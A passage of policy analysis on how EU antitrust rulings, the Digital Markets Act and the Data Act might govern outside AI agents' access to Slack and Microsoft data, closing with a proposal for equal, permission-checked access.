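European regulators have already dealt with a similar dispute. In July 2020, before Salesforce bought the company, Slack complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was bundling Teams with its Office suites. In June 2024 the Commission reached the preliminary view that this gave Teams an unfair advantage, and that limits on how well rivals worked with Microsoft's software may have increased it. The case was still open when Slack restricted outside apps' access to Slack data.

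Microsoft settled the case in September 2025 without a fine. It promised to sell Office suites without Teams at a lower price and to let European customers take their Teams messages to a competing product. It also promised that Teams' rivals would work effectively with certain Microsoft products. Most of the promises last seven years, but those on interoperability and moving data last ten. If Microsoft breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without proving the original case.

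These promises help agents only indirectly. They protect products that compete with Teams, so Slack benefits and Slackbot may too. OpenAI or Anthropic would gain little if it sold an agent but no messaging service. Slack made no promises, so the settlement does not stop it from limiting Glean.

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms. For example, it requires Microsoft to give outside software the same access to Windows features as its own services get, free of charge. Microsoft may take steps to protect Windows' security, but it must justify them as strictly necessary and proportionate, which is close to a legal test of whether security is a pretext. But when the Commission chose the first services to regulate in September 2023, it included Windows and left out Slack and Teams. Microsoft's OpenClaw controls are also hard to challenge under this rule, because each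 customer decides whether to block the agent on its own computers.

Slack might face more legal risk from the EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025. The act requires cloud services to help customers switch to a competitor or use two services side by side, including through open interfaces. A customer could argue that running Glean's search alongside Slack counts as using two services, and Slack could answer that a search index is a copy of the data in Slack, not a second service.

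Duties like these can make a default more permissive, because they let more agents reach more data. If a regulator made Slack open its archive to every search tool on request, the problem with outdated permissions would return on a larger scale. A better rule would give outside agents the same access as Slackbot under the same conditions, including a check of each person's current permissions. Slack could still tighten those conditions, but only if it tightened them for Slackbot too.
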